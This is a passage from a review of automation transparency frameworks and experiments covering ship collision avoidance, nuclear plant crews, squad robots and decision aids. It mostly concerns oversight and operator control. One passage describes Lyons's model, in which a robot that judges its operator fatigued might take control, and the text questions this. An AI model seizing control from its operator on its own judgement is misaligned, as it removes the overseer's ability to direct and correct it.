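Chen and colleagues collected examples of how a designer could display each level to someone directing several unmanned vehicles. For level 1, a dashed line on a map can show a proposed route and turn solid once the operator confirms the plan. For level 2, a vehicle's icon can be larger if the vehicle would reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity can show how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can then see that the agent did not choose the closest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the right equipment. For level 3, wide margins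 around a projected path can show uncertainty in the agent's prediction of how closely the vehicle will follow it.

SAT borrows from Endsley's theory, but its levels describe what a system discloses rather than what a person knows. Endsley's levels build on one another, since nobody can understand something they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues call the SAT levels "simply different aspects" of transparency. An operator who is short of time might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning that connects them.

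Chen and colleagues were aiming for calibrated trust, so they did not expect a transparent display to raise trust in every case. A display that shows that an agent is unreliable should lower trust.

### Where uncertainty belongs

The 2014 model attaches uncertainty only to predictions, at level 3. The National Academies committee summarises a scheme by Endsley and Debra Jones that covers uncertainty in the data, in the system's interpretation of the data, in its projections, and in whether a chosen action will work. On a ship, for example, a radar echo might be faint, and the system might be unable to determine whether the echo is a fishing boat, whether the other vessel will hold its course, or whether a turn will leave enough room. The first two kinds of uncertainty concern the present and do not fit naturally into a level reserved for the future.

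This difficulty arose in the Army's own designs for the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In the 2014 plans for the robot's display, level 2 included icons for information the robot lacked, such as the strength of the radio signal along a possible route. Missing information is a form of uncertainty, but the designers listed it under reasoning.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe a later experiment with the same robot in which the researchers separated uncertainty from the three levels and labelled it "U". They showed some of this uncertainty as blurred areas around the level 1 icons, which represented things the robot had perceived in its surroundings. The model had originally placed uncertainty at level 3.

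### The two-way version of SAT

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also expanded SAT into a "Dynamic SAT" model, because they expected agents to become teammates rather than tools. It keeps the agent's goals and actions, its reasoning and its projections, but connects them in loops. In their example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree first determines which obstacles matter and what the vehicle expects to happen. If it meets an obstruction, it changes its predictions and can later use what it learned to plan a better route to the sign. If it gets stuck in a mud puddle, its position no longer matches its prediction, so it has to adopt a new goal and plan again. A display that showed only the original plan would soon be out of date.

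The larger change is that the person can question the agent's reasoning, correct its predictions or change its plan at any point. Suppose an agent has picked a plan to satisfy three constraints and displays all three. An operator who has seen intelligence reports that the agent cannot access may know that one constraint is unimportant, and can tell the agent to ignore it. If the agent had shown only its recommendation, the operator might not have realised that a better plan was available.

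The agent also needs information from the operator. It cannot produce the best plan without accurate information about the operator's intent, constraints and overall objective. Both need current information about which tasks each is responsible for, which they share, and how those responsibilities are changing.

This version is plausible, but it was largely a proposal when it appeared. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues reviewed experiments that mostly tested information flowing from the agent to the person, and they left the benefits of two-way communication to future studies. The squad robot took a small step toward two-way communication by displaying its estimate of what its human teammates were doing, which at least let them notice a mistake. Chen and colleagues also suggested adding a chat box to one simulation, but warned that it would require either extensive operator training or an agent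 that could read natural language well. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, though a machine that understands an instruction may still misjudge the intention behind it.

### What a robot discloses about itself and about its operator

Lyons thought earlier researchers had defined transparency too narrowly. Some had limited it to explaining a robot's unexpected behaviour, and others to stating how reliable a system was. His framework has six parts, which he calls models. Four are "robot-to-human" models, which cover the robot and its view of the world.

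The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the general principles it follows when dealing with people. For example, if a robot might override an instruction, its operator should know beforehand when and why that could happen. The task model covers what the robot is doing now, including its goals, progress, capabilities and errors. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who believes it is returning to base will suspect a fault.

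The analytical model covers how the robot reaches its decisions. An operator who knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensor data can take more control of the navigation after learning that someone has compromised the sensors. The environment model covers the robot's information about its surroundings, such as terrain, weather, threats and time limits. A flying robot might have to climb to avoid hostile fire, and its operator should know that its sensors work less well at that height.

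The two remaining parts, the teamwork model and the human state model, are labeled "robot-of-human". The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the robot's estimate of the operator's workload, emotions and physical condition. A robot that detected overload might offer to do more of the work. If it detected dangerous fatigue, it might sound an alert or take control.

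A car that takes over from a tired driver does far more than disclose information, and it may be wrong about the driver's condition. Lyons's requirement that the robot communicate its understanding of the person is a partial safeguard, because an operator who can see that the system has classed them as exhausted can object. But the framework does not settle whether the operator or the system should prevail when they disagree.

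Lyons expected only some of the six parts to appear on a screen. He thought that training could be crucial for understanding a robot's purpose and methods of analysis, and that displays were useful for information about tasks and surroundings as they change. He also warned against drawing conclusions from studies in which novices use a robot briefly, since people who know it well might rely on it quite differently. His framework is harder to test than a list of display items, because an experimenter would have to control what participants learned beforehand as well as what they saw.

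*Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (Lyons and Havig, 2014) describes the goal more compactly as shared awareness and shared intent. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) extends that goal to the people who design and test a system, as well as its users. This extension is useful in the case of the 737 MAX, where the pilots were not the only people who misunderstood MCAS.

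### Coactive design

Coactive design is a method for deriving what a display should show from the work that people and machines do together. Matthew Johnson and colleagues described it in a 2014 article in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction*. They focused on interdependence, meaning the ways in which each party needs the other's help or could benefit from it, and named three requirements for managing it.

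Observability means each party shows the others the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability means each party behaves regularly enough for the others to plan around it. Directability means each party can influence what the others do. Christoffersen and Woods had asked for properties close to observability and directability in 2002, but they treated the machine's future behaviour as part of observability.

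To apply the method, a designer goes through a task step by step, asking who could perform each step, how reliably, and how someone else could help. Suppose a ship's system tracks other vessels well but sometimes mistakes a small sailing boat for a motor boat. A navigator with a camera image could catch the mistake. The display therefore needs to show the image and the system's classification, and the navigator needs a control for correcting the classification. A designer working from a general list might have included the classification but forgotten the control.

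Whether directability counts as transparency is debatable, since a passenger can see what a bus driver is doing without being able to steer. Alonso and de la Puente describe observability and predictability as one of the most common ways of understanding transparency in human-robot interaction, and leave out directability. Chen and colleagues recommended that a transparent interface include directability and a "what if" mode for comparing solutions, but neither is a category in their three levels.

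### A ship about to turn

A ship's automatic collision-avoidance system is a good test of the frameworks because its supervisor has to judge a specific action before it happens. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) shows a radar display drawn for such a system. In the example, the ship is meeting another vessel head-on and is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

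They already had a list of the information a supervisor might need, from an analysis of the navigator's task. But the list didn't specify how much to show or when, and they expected that showing everything at once would overload people. So they divided the information into layers, using a simple model in which a system acquires information, analyses it, makes a decision and carries it out.

They put the decision in the first layer, reasoning that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid a collision at all. This layer shows the planned track for the next 18 minutes, the letters "GW" for "give way", and the ship's current and next actions. The analysis layer marks the vessel on a collision course in red and another vessel that matters to the manoeuvre in orange. It also shows where the ship has room to manoeuvre and what the system considered in choosing a safe speed. The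 last layer adds every other vessel the system has identified and the condition of its sensors.

The following table applies the other frameworks to the same turn. The frameworks do not specify displays for this ship, so the entries are interpretations, and another designer could reasonably fill them in differently.

| Framework | What the navigator would see |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose, process and performance | That the system's job is to avoid collisions within the navigation rules; that it has classed the encounter as head-on and applied the rule for giving way; how reliably it is tracking the other ship and has handled similar encounters |
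| SAT | Level 1: present course and speed, and the planned 12-degree turn. Level 2: the ship on a collision course, and the nearby vessel that limits the choice of manoeuvre. Level 3: the predicted passing distance after the turn, the chance of success, and doubt about the other ship's movements |
| Two-way SAT | All of the SAT information, the system's understanding of the navigator's priorities, and a way to correct its assumptions or constraints |
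| Lyons | The system's purpose and principles; the turn and its progress; how the system combines radar with other data; traffic, weather and nearby land; who is responsible for steering; whether the system has judged the navigator to be overloaded or tired |
| Coactive design | What the system has detected and is doing; the track it will follow; controls to delay, change or cancel the turn |

Every framework except purpose, process and performance has an obvious place for the turn itself. That framework would cover the system's job and its record, but might omit the turn, which is what the navigator most urgently needs to know. Coactive design and two-way SAT most clearly provide for a way for the navigator to change the turn. Lyons comes close by suggesting that operators should be able to switch between levels of automation.

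The National Academies committee compared several frameworks and found that most include the system's current state, and that researchers generally agree on disclosing its goals, plans and progress. They agree less about disclosing the raw data behind an assessment, constraints in the environment, and the system's past performance. The committee also found that experiments on transparency displayed widely varying information, and it called for research into which kinds are most valuable.

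A framework alone cannot settle the order of display. Van de Merwe and colleagues put the decision before the evidence for a practical reason and had two navigators review the result. They were preparing for an experiment, though, and had not yet tested whether people supervised better with it. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, later found that participants preferred layers that helped them anticipate events, but preference is weaker evidence than performance.

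### Criticisms of the SAT model

The ship example also shows a weakness in SAT. The system is turning because it predicts that the two vessels will otherwise pass too close. A designer could defend placing that prediction in level 2, as the reason for the turn, or in level 3, as a projection. The planned track is also ambiguous because it is both a proposed action and a forecast of where the ship will be.

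Skraaning and colleagues have criticised SAT for weak conceptual foundations, ambiguous content and structure, and trying to cover too much. (They also credit it to the Air Force's research laboratory, although it came from the Army's.) One conceptual problem is how SAT turns Endsley's levels of awareness into levels of information. It pairs facts about the present with perception, reasons with understanding, and forecasts with anticipation, but people can also work out a reason from a forecast, or a forecast from a reason. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants in the squad robot experiment understood the robot's reasoning better when the display added predictions to the reasons it already gave. This suggests that a level of information can support more than the matching level of awareness.

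Researchers have also used the levels in a way that fits poorly with the original model. Chen and colleagues described the levels as separate aspects and said a hurried operator might need only the proposed action and its outcome. But in the experiments reviewed in 2018 that compared several SAT levels, researchers added first actions, then reasons, then predictions. None tested actions and predictions without reasons, so they cannot show whether a hurried operator would do as well with the shorter display.

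The more damaging criticism for a designer is that the same kind of information appears at different levels. Even in the founding report, Chen and colleagues list an agent's "history of past performance" under both level 2 and level 3. In their plans for managing unmanned vehicles, they treat a vehicle's available fuel as basic information at level 1 and as a resource constraint at level 2. In their plans for the squad robot, they classify as reasoning a warning that rough ground might overheat the robot, although the warning is plainly a prediction.

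The later displays have similar problems. In the squad robot experiment, the display that was supposed to contain only level 1 information included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. The level 2 display added the main "motivator" behind its actions, such as saving time. It is hard to see why an influence on the robot's reasoning should count as basic information while a motive counts as a reason.

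Two experiments on an agent that recommended plans for unmanned vehicles used the label "level 3" for different displays. Researchers from the Army laboratory helped to write both papers. According to Bhaskara, the level 3 display in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues added statements of uncertainty, for example that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown. In the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, it added predictions of how well each plan would do on time, fuel and sensor coverage, and a separate, higher condition added uncertainty. Someone who read only the labels might think that both experiments had tested the same addition. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that such inconsistencies make it hard to verify that a display follows the model, and they say that Bhaskara and two co-authors noticed the problem independently in 2020.

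SAT's proponents can reply that it is a guide for designers to adapt to each task. Chen and colleagues wrote that not every level may be necessary, and ended their report by asking other researchers to compare designs, test them in several fields and compile guidelines from the results. Bhaskara likewise reads the model as making the requirements depend on context. A soldier walking beside a robot and an operator planning a base's defence do different jobs, so their displays should differ. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues regard the variety of their projects as evidence that the model is useful in different contexts.

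This answers the complaint that the displays differ well enough, but it does not explain why similar information appears at different levels. A guide can let designers omit predictions and still define clearly what counts as a prediction. Without clear definitions, researchers cannot easily combine their results, and Skraaning and colleagues consider the experimental record too inconsistent to validate the model. They also describe the alternative frameworks as largely untested, so SAT's faults may be better known partly because more people have tried to use it.

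SAT can still be of some use to a designer as three questions: what is the system doing, why, and what does it expect to happen? Asking them would prompt the designer of the ship's display to include the predicted passing distance, even if nobody could agree on which SAT level it belonged to. But a specification should name the passing distance. If it required only "level 3 transparency", one supplier could provide a forecast and another a warning that the forecast was uncertain, and a reviewer would have no clear grounds for rejecting either.

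## Displays that show what the automation is doing now

Operators usually need to know what a machine is doing now before they can use its explanations or forecasts. Control rooms are a good example of how designers show this, because a large plant contains more automation than anyone could follow unaided.

In a nuclear plant, a controller might adjust a valve to hold a water level steady, while an interlock keeps a pump from starting until the valve in front of it is open. A protection shuts down equipment that is about to be damaged, and an automatic program runs a short sequence, such as starting a standby pump. These functions are component-level automation, because each one controls a single piece of equipment. They are fairly simple, but they act without operator input, and a single fault can trigger several of them within seconds. An operator who sees a valve close may not know whether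 a colleague, a controller or a protection closed it.

### Marks, pages and spoken reports

The simplest remedy is a status mark on the plant diagram, next to the component. A small symbol beside a valve can show that a controller is opening it, or that an interlock is blocking it. The operator already looks there to check the valve, so they don't have to search for the mark.

A display has to make clear whether it describes the automation or the equipment. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room light showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought this meant the valve was closed, but it had stuck open. *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* (2005) sets out the distinctions designers should make between the person, the automation and the plant, and shows that automation displays in some nuclear plants do not make them.

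A mark has little room, so designers also give controllers and programs their own pages, which can show settings, limits and the current step. These pages can easily give the operator too much detail. Stephanie Guerlain, Greg Jamieson and two colleagues described an example in *The MPC Elucidator*, a 2002 paper reprinted in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), the proceedings of a Norwegian human factors forum. They studied controllers that use a mathematical model to run large sections of a refinery. Operators had to follow these controllers through tables of numbers spread over several pages, which helped them little when they needed to monitor the controller, diagnose trouble or make changes. The redesign used "representation aiding", in which a graphic shows relationships that operators would otherwise have to work out.

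A spoken report reaches operators wherever they are looking, and it comes closest to what Norman wanted, which was something like the running talk of a good crew. The system might announce only that a pump has stopped, or add that it stopped because its oil pressure fell. But speech interrupts whatever the operator is doing, and an operator who misses the report needs a written copy.

### Two experiments with component-level automation

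Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the workings of a whole nuclear plant. In two of them, the crews ran the plant and responded to upsets while component-level automation worked in the background. The transparent interface showed automatic activity next to the components, had dedicated displays for controllers and programs, and reported the automation's activities in speech as well as on screen.

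The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues reports that crews using the transparent interface responded faster to both minor and major upsets. They also detected more process deviations, such as alarms, and did better at reaching their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. The experiments measured workload by asking crews to rate the complexity of their task, and crews rated it lower with the transparent interface. Advocates of transparency hope for this result, since the crews found the work easier even though they had more to look at and listen to.

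The evidence that the displays improved situation awareness is weaker than the evidence that they sped up responses and improved detection. In the first experiment, the feedback told crews what equipment had failed but not why, and their awareness did not improve. In the second, awareness was higher when the spoken reports included a diagnosis than when they described only behaviour or when there was no speech. However, the researchers measured this with a questionnaire on which operators rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

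These experiments appear to be much older than the 2019 article. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. They also compared an interface with graphical and spoken feedback to one that left crews to infer what the automation was doing. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) dates two experiments in this programme to 2000 and 2001. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) reports that Halden's researchers have since reanalysed their older simulator data.

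Britt and colleagues gave a less uniform account of the results. Their crews handled two types of automation malfunction. The first experiment showed no clear effect of the interface on how well the crew and the automation performed together, but it suggested specific design changes. The second showed a clear effect. These may be the same experiments that the 2019 article describes, where both count as support for transparency. If so, the benefit depended partly on how well the displays were designed, and a designer who merely adds feedback may not achieve it at the first attempt.

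### An agent that starts up the plant

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures. Researchers call this agent-oriented automation, because operators can treat it as a single actor. The agent took the plant through a cold start-up, while the crew monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. The transparent version added two displays, which showed what the agent had done so far, which part of the sequence it was executing, the actions still to come, and any alerts.

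Slides by Jamieson in Johnsen's volume appear to show the same system. One display used circles to show the status of the activities planned to reach an operational goal, with details of the current step and its alarms. Another divided a ring into sectors, one for each part of the start-up procedure. The crew could leave the agent off or set it to automatic, which made it work towards 50 percent reactor power. If it met a problem, such as a fault in the steam that seals the turbine shaft, it paused and kept the plant as it was. The crew then had to solve the problem and press "Continue".

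This time the transparent displays brought no clear benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle to this kind of automation.

| Measure | Component-level automation (Experiments 1 and 2) | Automated procedures (Experiment 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
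| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in Experiment 1; better in Experiment 2 with spoken diagnosis | No difference |
| Reaching the goal | Better | No difference |

Crews with the agent displays also checked system information less often. Their poorer detection is the most worrying result, because a large part of a supervisor's job is noticing what the automation has missed.

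### Why the benefit did not carry over

The separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. The crews lost no information by having them, so missing data cannot explain the fall in detection. But an operator reading the agent's list of steps is not looking at pressures and temperatures. The component-level interface also had dedicated pages, but it marked the plant diagram as well, and crews could hear a spoken report without looking away from the plant.

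Crews may also have trusted the agent too much. According to Jamieson's slides, the displays increased trust in the automation. A crew that watches an agent complete one step after another has some reason to think the start-up is going well, and may therefore check less. Crews also detected problems less well with the agent than without it, according to the slides. This suggests that automating the procedure caused some of the decline in detection and that the displays failed to correct it.

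The crews' job had changed as well. Someone running a plant can immediately use the news that a protection has closed a valve, but someone watching an agent has less use for each update until the agent pauses. The operators thought the design gave a good overview and helped them predict what would come next, but they were unsure what strategy to follow when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it. Christoffersen and Woods would have called this a lack of directability.

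Another possibility is that the displays gave the crews too little new information. A licensed operator knows the start-up procedure and can often guess which step the agent has reached by looking at the plant, though an unexpected interlock is much harder to guess. Skraaning and Jamieson describe transparency as a way to compensate for automation whose influence on components is hidden, and the influence of an agent following a familiar procedure may not be very hidden.

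The experiments cannot separate these explanations because the type of automation, the displays, the crew's task and the measure of situation awareness all changed from one experiment to the next. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a start-up experiment from 2009, probably this one, in which several conditions varied at once. A more informative test would keep the same agent and show its current step on a separate page in one version and on the plant diagram in the other. If detection recovered in the second version, the location of the information would be the likely cause; otherwise, the change in the crew's job would be a better explanation.

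### Ecological interfaces

Even a well-placed display of an agent's steps can show only what the agent has detected. Skraaning lists ways automation can fail as a system even when none of its own parts is broken. It may pursue its goals without detecting that a component has failed, or its own activity may hide the failure. In either case, the agent's display would show a start-up proceeding normally.

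An ecological interface is designed around the plant rather than the automation. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed the approach around 1990, and *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) quotes a passage that describes it as "trying to make the interface transparent". This is yet another sense of the word, in which the operator is supposed to see through the interface to the process. The operator can then judge the automation by whether it keeps the process within its limits.

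The method builds on Rasmussen's account of three ways people use information. They can respond to it directly, as a driver does when the car drifts in its lane. They can recognise it as a sign that calls for a familiar rule, or they can reason about what it means. Reasoning is slow and prone to error, but operators need it when something happens that no procedure covers. The designer therefore analyses what the process is for, the physical laws that govern it and the equipment that carries it out. The designer then draws the important relationships as shapes on the display, so that operators can see when one is violated instead of having to calculate it.

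Take a tank of water. The volume in it changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow:

rate of change of volume = inflow − outflow

Suppose 10 litres flow into and out of a tank every second, so its level is steady. Then the tank springs a leak of 2 litres per second. An automatic controller detects the falling level and opens the inlet valve until the inflow reaches 12 litres per second, which steadies the level again. A status mark would correctly show that the controller is working and the level is normal, but it would not show the leak. The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 similarly masked a growing imbalance.

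An ecological display might draw the inflow and the outflow as two bars, with a line between their ends whose slope shows how fast the level should be changing. After the leak, the line slopes because the inflow of 12 litres per second exceeds the outflow of 10, but the level does not move. The operator can see that 2 litres per second are unaccounted for, which means either a leak or a false reading. The display can reveal this fault even if its designers did not foresee it, which partly answers Norman's worry that a warning written for one accident would not help with the next.

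Ecological interfaces also have drawbacks. The analysis takes a lot of work, and it suits processes that obey well-understood laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy, better than a robot's choice of route. The display needs enough working sensors to show the relationships. It also doesn't show what the automation will do next. Someone watching the tank display could see that the controller was masking a leak, but not that an automatic program was about to start another pump. A project description from the Research Council of Norway lists "transparent automation" as one way to build on ecological design, which fits the idea that operators need both kinds of information.

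Early tests of the approach relied on students. Researchers from Halden and the universities of Toronto and Waterloo later designed ecological displays for part of a boiling water reactor and compared them with conventional diagrams in a full-scope simulator with licensed operators. The ecological displays improved situation awareness when crews were detecting events for which they had no procedure, but made little difference otherwise. This fits the theory, but the benefit is narrower than a designer might hope for from such an expensive analysis.

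### Watching a robot

The US Army tested displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, the supply-carrying robot described earlier, on people who had nothing to control. In the first experiment, Boyce and colleagues showed participants a small vehicle icon moving along a fixed path through a landscape where some areas were hazardous and others would help the robot perform better. The participants played a soldier who keeps the squad informed about the robot, and answered questions about what it was doing.

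Boyce and colleagues divided 45 college students into three groups. The first saw only a robot's current status. The second also saw the areas that constrained or helped the robot, and the third saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and the uncertainty. The researchers expected awareness, trust and workload to rise with each addition, but they found no significant differences in awareness or workload. On one survey, trust rose over the session only in the second group, which is hard to explain if trust grows with the amount of information.

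Boyce and colleagues concluded that the experiment showed the potential of such displays to improve soldiers' trust and awareness. That conclusion is generous, because the experiment found no improvement in awareness and none of the participants took part as soldiers. But the experiment is not strong evidence against the displays either, because with an average of 15 people in a group, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The task of watching an icon follow a fixed path was also not very absorbing, and the researchers kept a camera on the participants in case they began to fall asleep.

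Later experiments made the task somewhat harder by having participants watch the robot and its display through a video feed while also looking out for threats in the surroundings. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that in one experiment, adding hazards, constraints and uncertainty to the display helped people understand the situation and anticipate what would happen, but in another, adding the reasons for what the display showed did not improve awareness. One experiment recorded eye movements and found that people looked at the fuller displays for longer at a time, a sign that they were processing more information. There was little evidence that transparency changed how accurately people spotted targets around them. Selkowitz and colleagues reported gains in awareness in 2016, but Skraaning and colleagues describe those gains as small and add that other predictions in that work failed.

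Participants in these experiments only watched the robot, so they had little use for better awareness. The experiments can therefore show whether people understood the display, but not whether they would supervise the robot better. A soldier who had to stop the robot before it blocked the squad's path might look at the same icons very differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people take in everything a display adds.

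### Thirty-four navigators

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe's thesis, describes how researchers developed and tested the layered ship display from the previous section. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision. They then refined the displays in workshops with five navigators and tested the result on 34.

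In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked these navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, two levels of traffic complexity and four levels of transparency. Situation awareness rose with transparency, but workload did not change. The thesis also reports an effect on task performance.

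This is better evidence for ships than the squad member studies are for soldiers, because the participants were professionals and the displays showed answers to questions that navigators had raised. It was also a demanding test of workload because some of the situations were deliberately complex, but even the display with the most information did not cause the overload that the researchers had feared.

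But each of the experiment's 16 situations gave the navigator a reason to look at the display. On a real ship, a navigator standing watch might go for hours without the system doing anything of interest, and would first have to notice that a situation had arisen. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a day to notice that their ship was off course. Because the experiment directed people to the display, it cannot show whether the display would help in a case like that.

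### What the operators had to do

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues also covers two experiments with drones. Participants monitored the aircraft, flew avoidance manoeuvres by hand when a hazard appeared, and searched for items on the ground. The displays showed the aircraft's past, present or projected path, or messages about what it could currently do. One message was a request for the participant to control altitude and speed because the drone could follow its flight path by itself. Participants had better awareness and lower workload, and there was some evidence that they began avoidance manoeuvres sooner.

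| Study | What the operator had to do | Situation awareness with more transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halden, Experiments 1 and 2 | Run the plant and respond to upsets | Better in one experiment, with spoken diagnosis |
| Halden, Experiment 3 | Monitor an agent and step in when it paused | No difference |
| Squad member | Watch a robot and answer questions; in later studies, also look for threats | No difference at first, then mixed |
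| Drones | Monitor, take over to avoid hazards, and search | Better |
| Navigators | Interpret what a ship's system showed in 16 situations | Better |

Transparency may help when people have a definite question to answer, such as whether a planned turn is safe. That would explain why the navigators gained from it, though they interpreted information rather than steering. The drone's message fits this explanation too, because participants learned from it exactly which part of the flying was now theirs. The drone experiments, the first two Halden experiments and most of the squad member results fit another explanation, that transparency helps people who have to act and does little for people who only watch. The navigators' results fit that one less well.

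Another experiment that required people to intervene found no such benefit. Guznov and colleagues (2020, summarised by Skraaning and colleagues) had participants monitor a simple robot on a track and put it back whenever it strayed. The robot reported what it detected and how it was turning, and in one version it also reported what it was trying to avoid. This extra information did not improve awareness, and it raised one part of the workload score, apparently because people had more to read. The shorter message may already have been enough, since people can easily guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle.

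The navigators and the nuclear crews were professionals, while the first squad member study used students, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the contrast comes from the task and how much from the participants' expertise. Expertise alone is clearly not enough to make such displays useful, because the licensed crews in Halden's third experiment gained nothing measurable from the agent displays.

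Where the information appeared may matter more. The navigators' displays showed the system's plans and the vessels it was tracking on the radar picture, which a navigator has to watch anyway, whereas the Halden agent had separate displays. A designer has good reason to put the information on the radar picture or the plant diagram, although no experiment here compared the two placements directly. According to Jamieson's slides, operators generally liked the agent displays, so their opinions would not show which placement works better.

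## Displays that show the reasons for a recommendation

When automation only gives advice, the operator must decide whether to accept or reject each recommendation. An experimenter who knows which recommendations are wrong can score every decision. These scores are a more reliable measure of a display's value than people's reports of how aware they felt.

A laboratory at the University of Western Australia has done much of this work. In its experiments, people choose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from an automated aid that is sometimes wrong. When the screen shows the aid's reasons, people usually get better at accepting correct advice, but often no better at catching wrong advice.

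### Choosing between two vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a typical version of the task, in which 131 students were given 200 missions each. In every mission, one of two candidate vehicles must search an area on a map. The candidates may be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. Each is scored on its travel time to the area, how easily outsiders could discover it, and its fuel use, and lower is better on all three. A separate window shows the weight of each score for that mission, such as 80, 10 and 10 percent, or 45, 45 and 10.

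The map also has four symbols for conditions such as rain. Each symbol raises or lowers one of the scores by a set amount, but only if it lies on a vehicle's path. A decision aid called the Recommender uses all this to calculate which vehicle is better and offers that one as Plan A. Participants have 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. They then learn whether they and the Recommender were right.

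The Recommender was right on 75 percent of missions. The students had good reason to check its advice, because they had chosen correctly on about 83 percent of the practice missions they did without it.

Each participant did 100 missions with each of two screens. The low-transparency screen showed the recommendation and a table with taller rows for the more heavily weighted scores, so participants could see how the Recommender ranked the scores in importance, but not how it had rated the vehicles. On the high-transparency screen, the table also marked which vehicle the Recommender had rated "better" and which "poorer" on each score. Three bar graphs showed its final figures for both vehicles. Each bar had symbols above it for any conditions the Recommender had taken into account, along with the amount it had added or subtracted, and a green outline marked the better vehicle.

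Suppose time counts for 80 percent. A drone would take 30 minutes, plus 14 for a thunderstorm on its path, and a ground vehicle would take 40. The ground vehicle is the right choice, but a Recommender that left out the storm would propose the drone. With the low-transparency screen, a participant could find the mistake only by doing the arithmetic. With the high-transparency screen, the drone's bar would read 30 and have no storm symbol above it, although the map shows one on the drone's path.

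Every wrong recommendation came from a mistake of this kind, in which the Recommender either missed a condition or used the wrong amount, so participants always had the information they needed to catch it. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the missions where the recommendation was correct, so that nobody could succeed by rejecting Plan A whenever the graph contained an error.

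### Measuring agreement

In signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, a right recommendation is the signal that a person tries to detect. The hit rate (H) is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts. The false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, and the correct rejection rate (1 − FA) is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects. A low hit rate indicates disuse, and a high false-alarm rate indicates misuse.

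Two further measures combine these rates:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.50, about 0.84 for 0.80 and about −0.25 for 0.40. Sensitivity, d', measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, c, measures a person's general tendency to agree or disagree, and is negative for someone who tends to agree.

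In a hypothetical example, a person completes 200 missions with an aid that is right on 150 of them. With a plain screen, they accept 80 percent of the right recommendations and 40 percent of the wrong ones. With a fuller screen, they accept 90 percent of the right recommendations and still accept 40 percent of the wrong ones. The last row of the table shows a different design, which doesn't change how many right recommendations the person accepts but helps them reject more of the wrong ones.

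| Screen | Right advice accepted (of 150) | Wrong advice accepted (of 50) | Correct choices (of 200) | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 120 | 20 | 150 (75%) | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Fuller | 135 | 20 | 165 (82.5%) | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Different design | 120 | 12 | 158 (79%) | 1.55 | −0.07 |

With the plain screen, the person is right 150 times, the same as someone who accepts all the advice. The fuller screen improves both accuracy and d', but the person catches no more wrong advice. With the other design, d' is almost the same as with the fuller screen, but the person accepts wrong advice eight fewer times. Reporting only d' therefore leaves out which error the display reduced, and that may matter a great deal to an operator if a wrong choice could sink a ship.

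Here, c falls from −0.29 to −0.51 only because the person accepts more correct advice. Researchers describe a fall in c as a greater bias towards agreeing with automation, which can wrongly suggest that the display has made people gullible.

### An encouraging early result

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), an agent recommended one of two plans for a team of uncrewed vehicles. Participants did eight missions with each of three screens, and the agent recommended the wrong plan in three of the eight. The simplest screen showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The third also showed what the agent was uncertain about.

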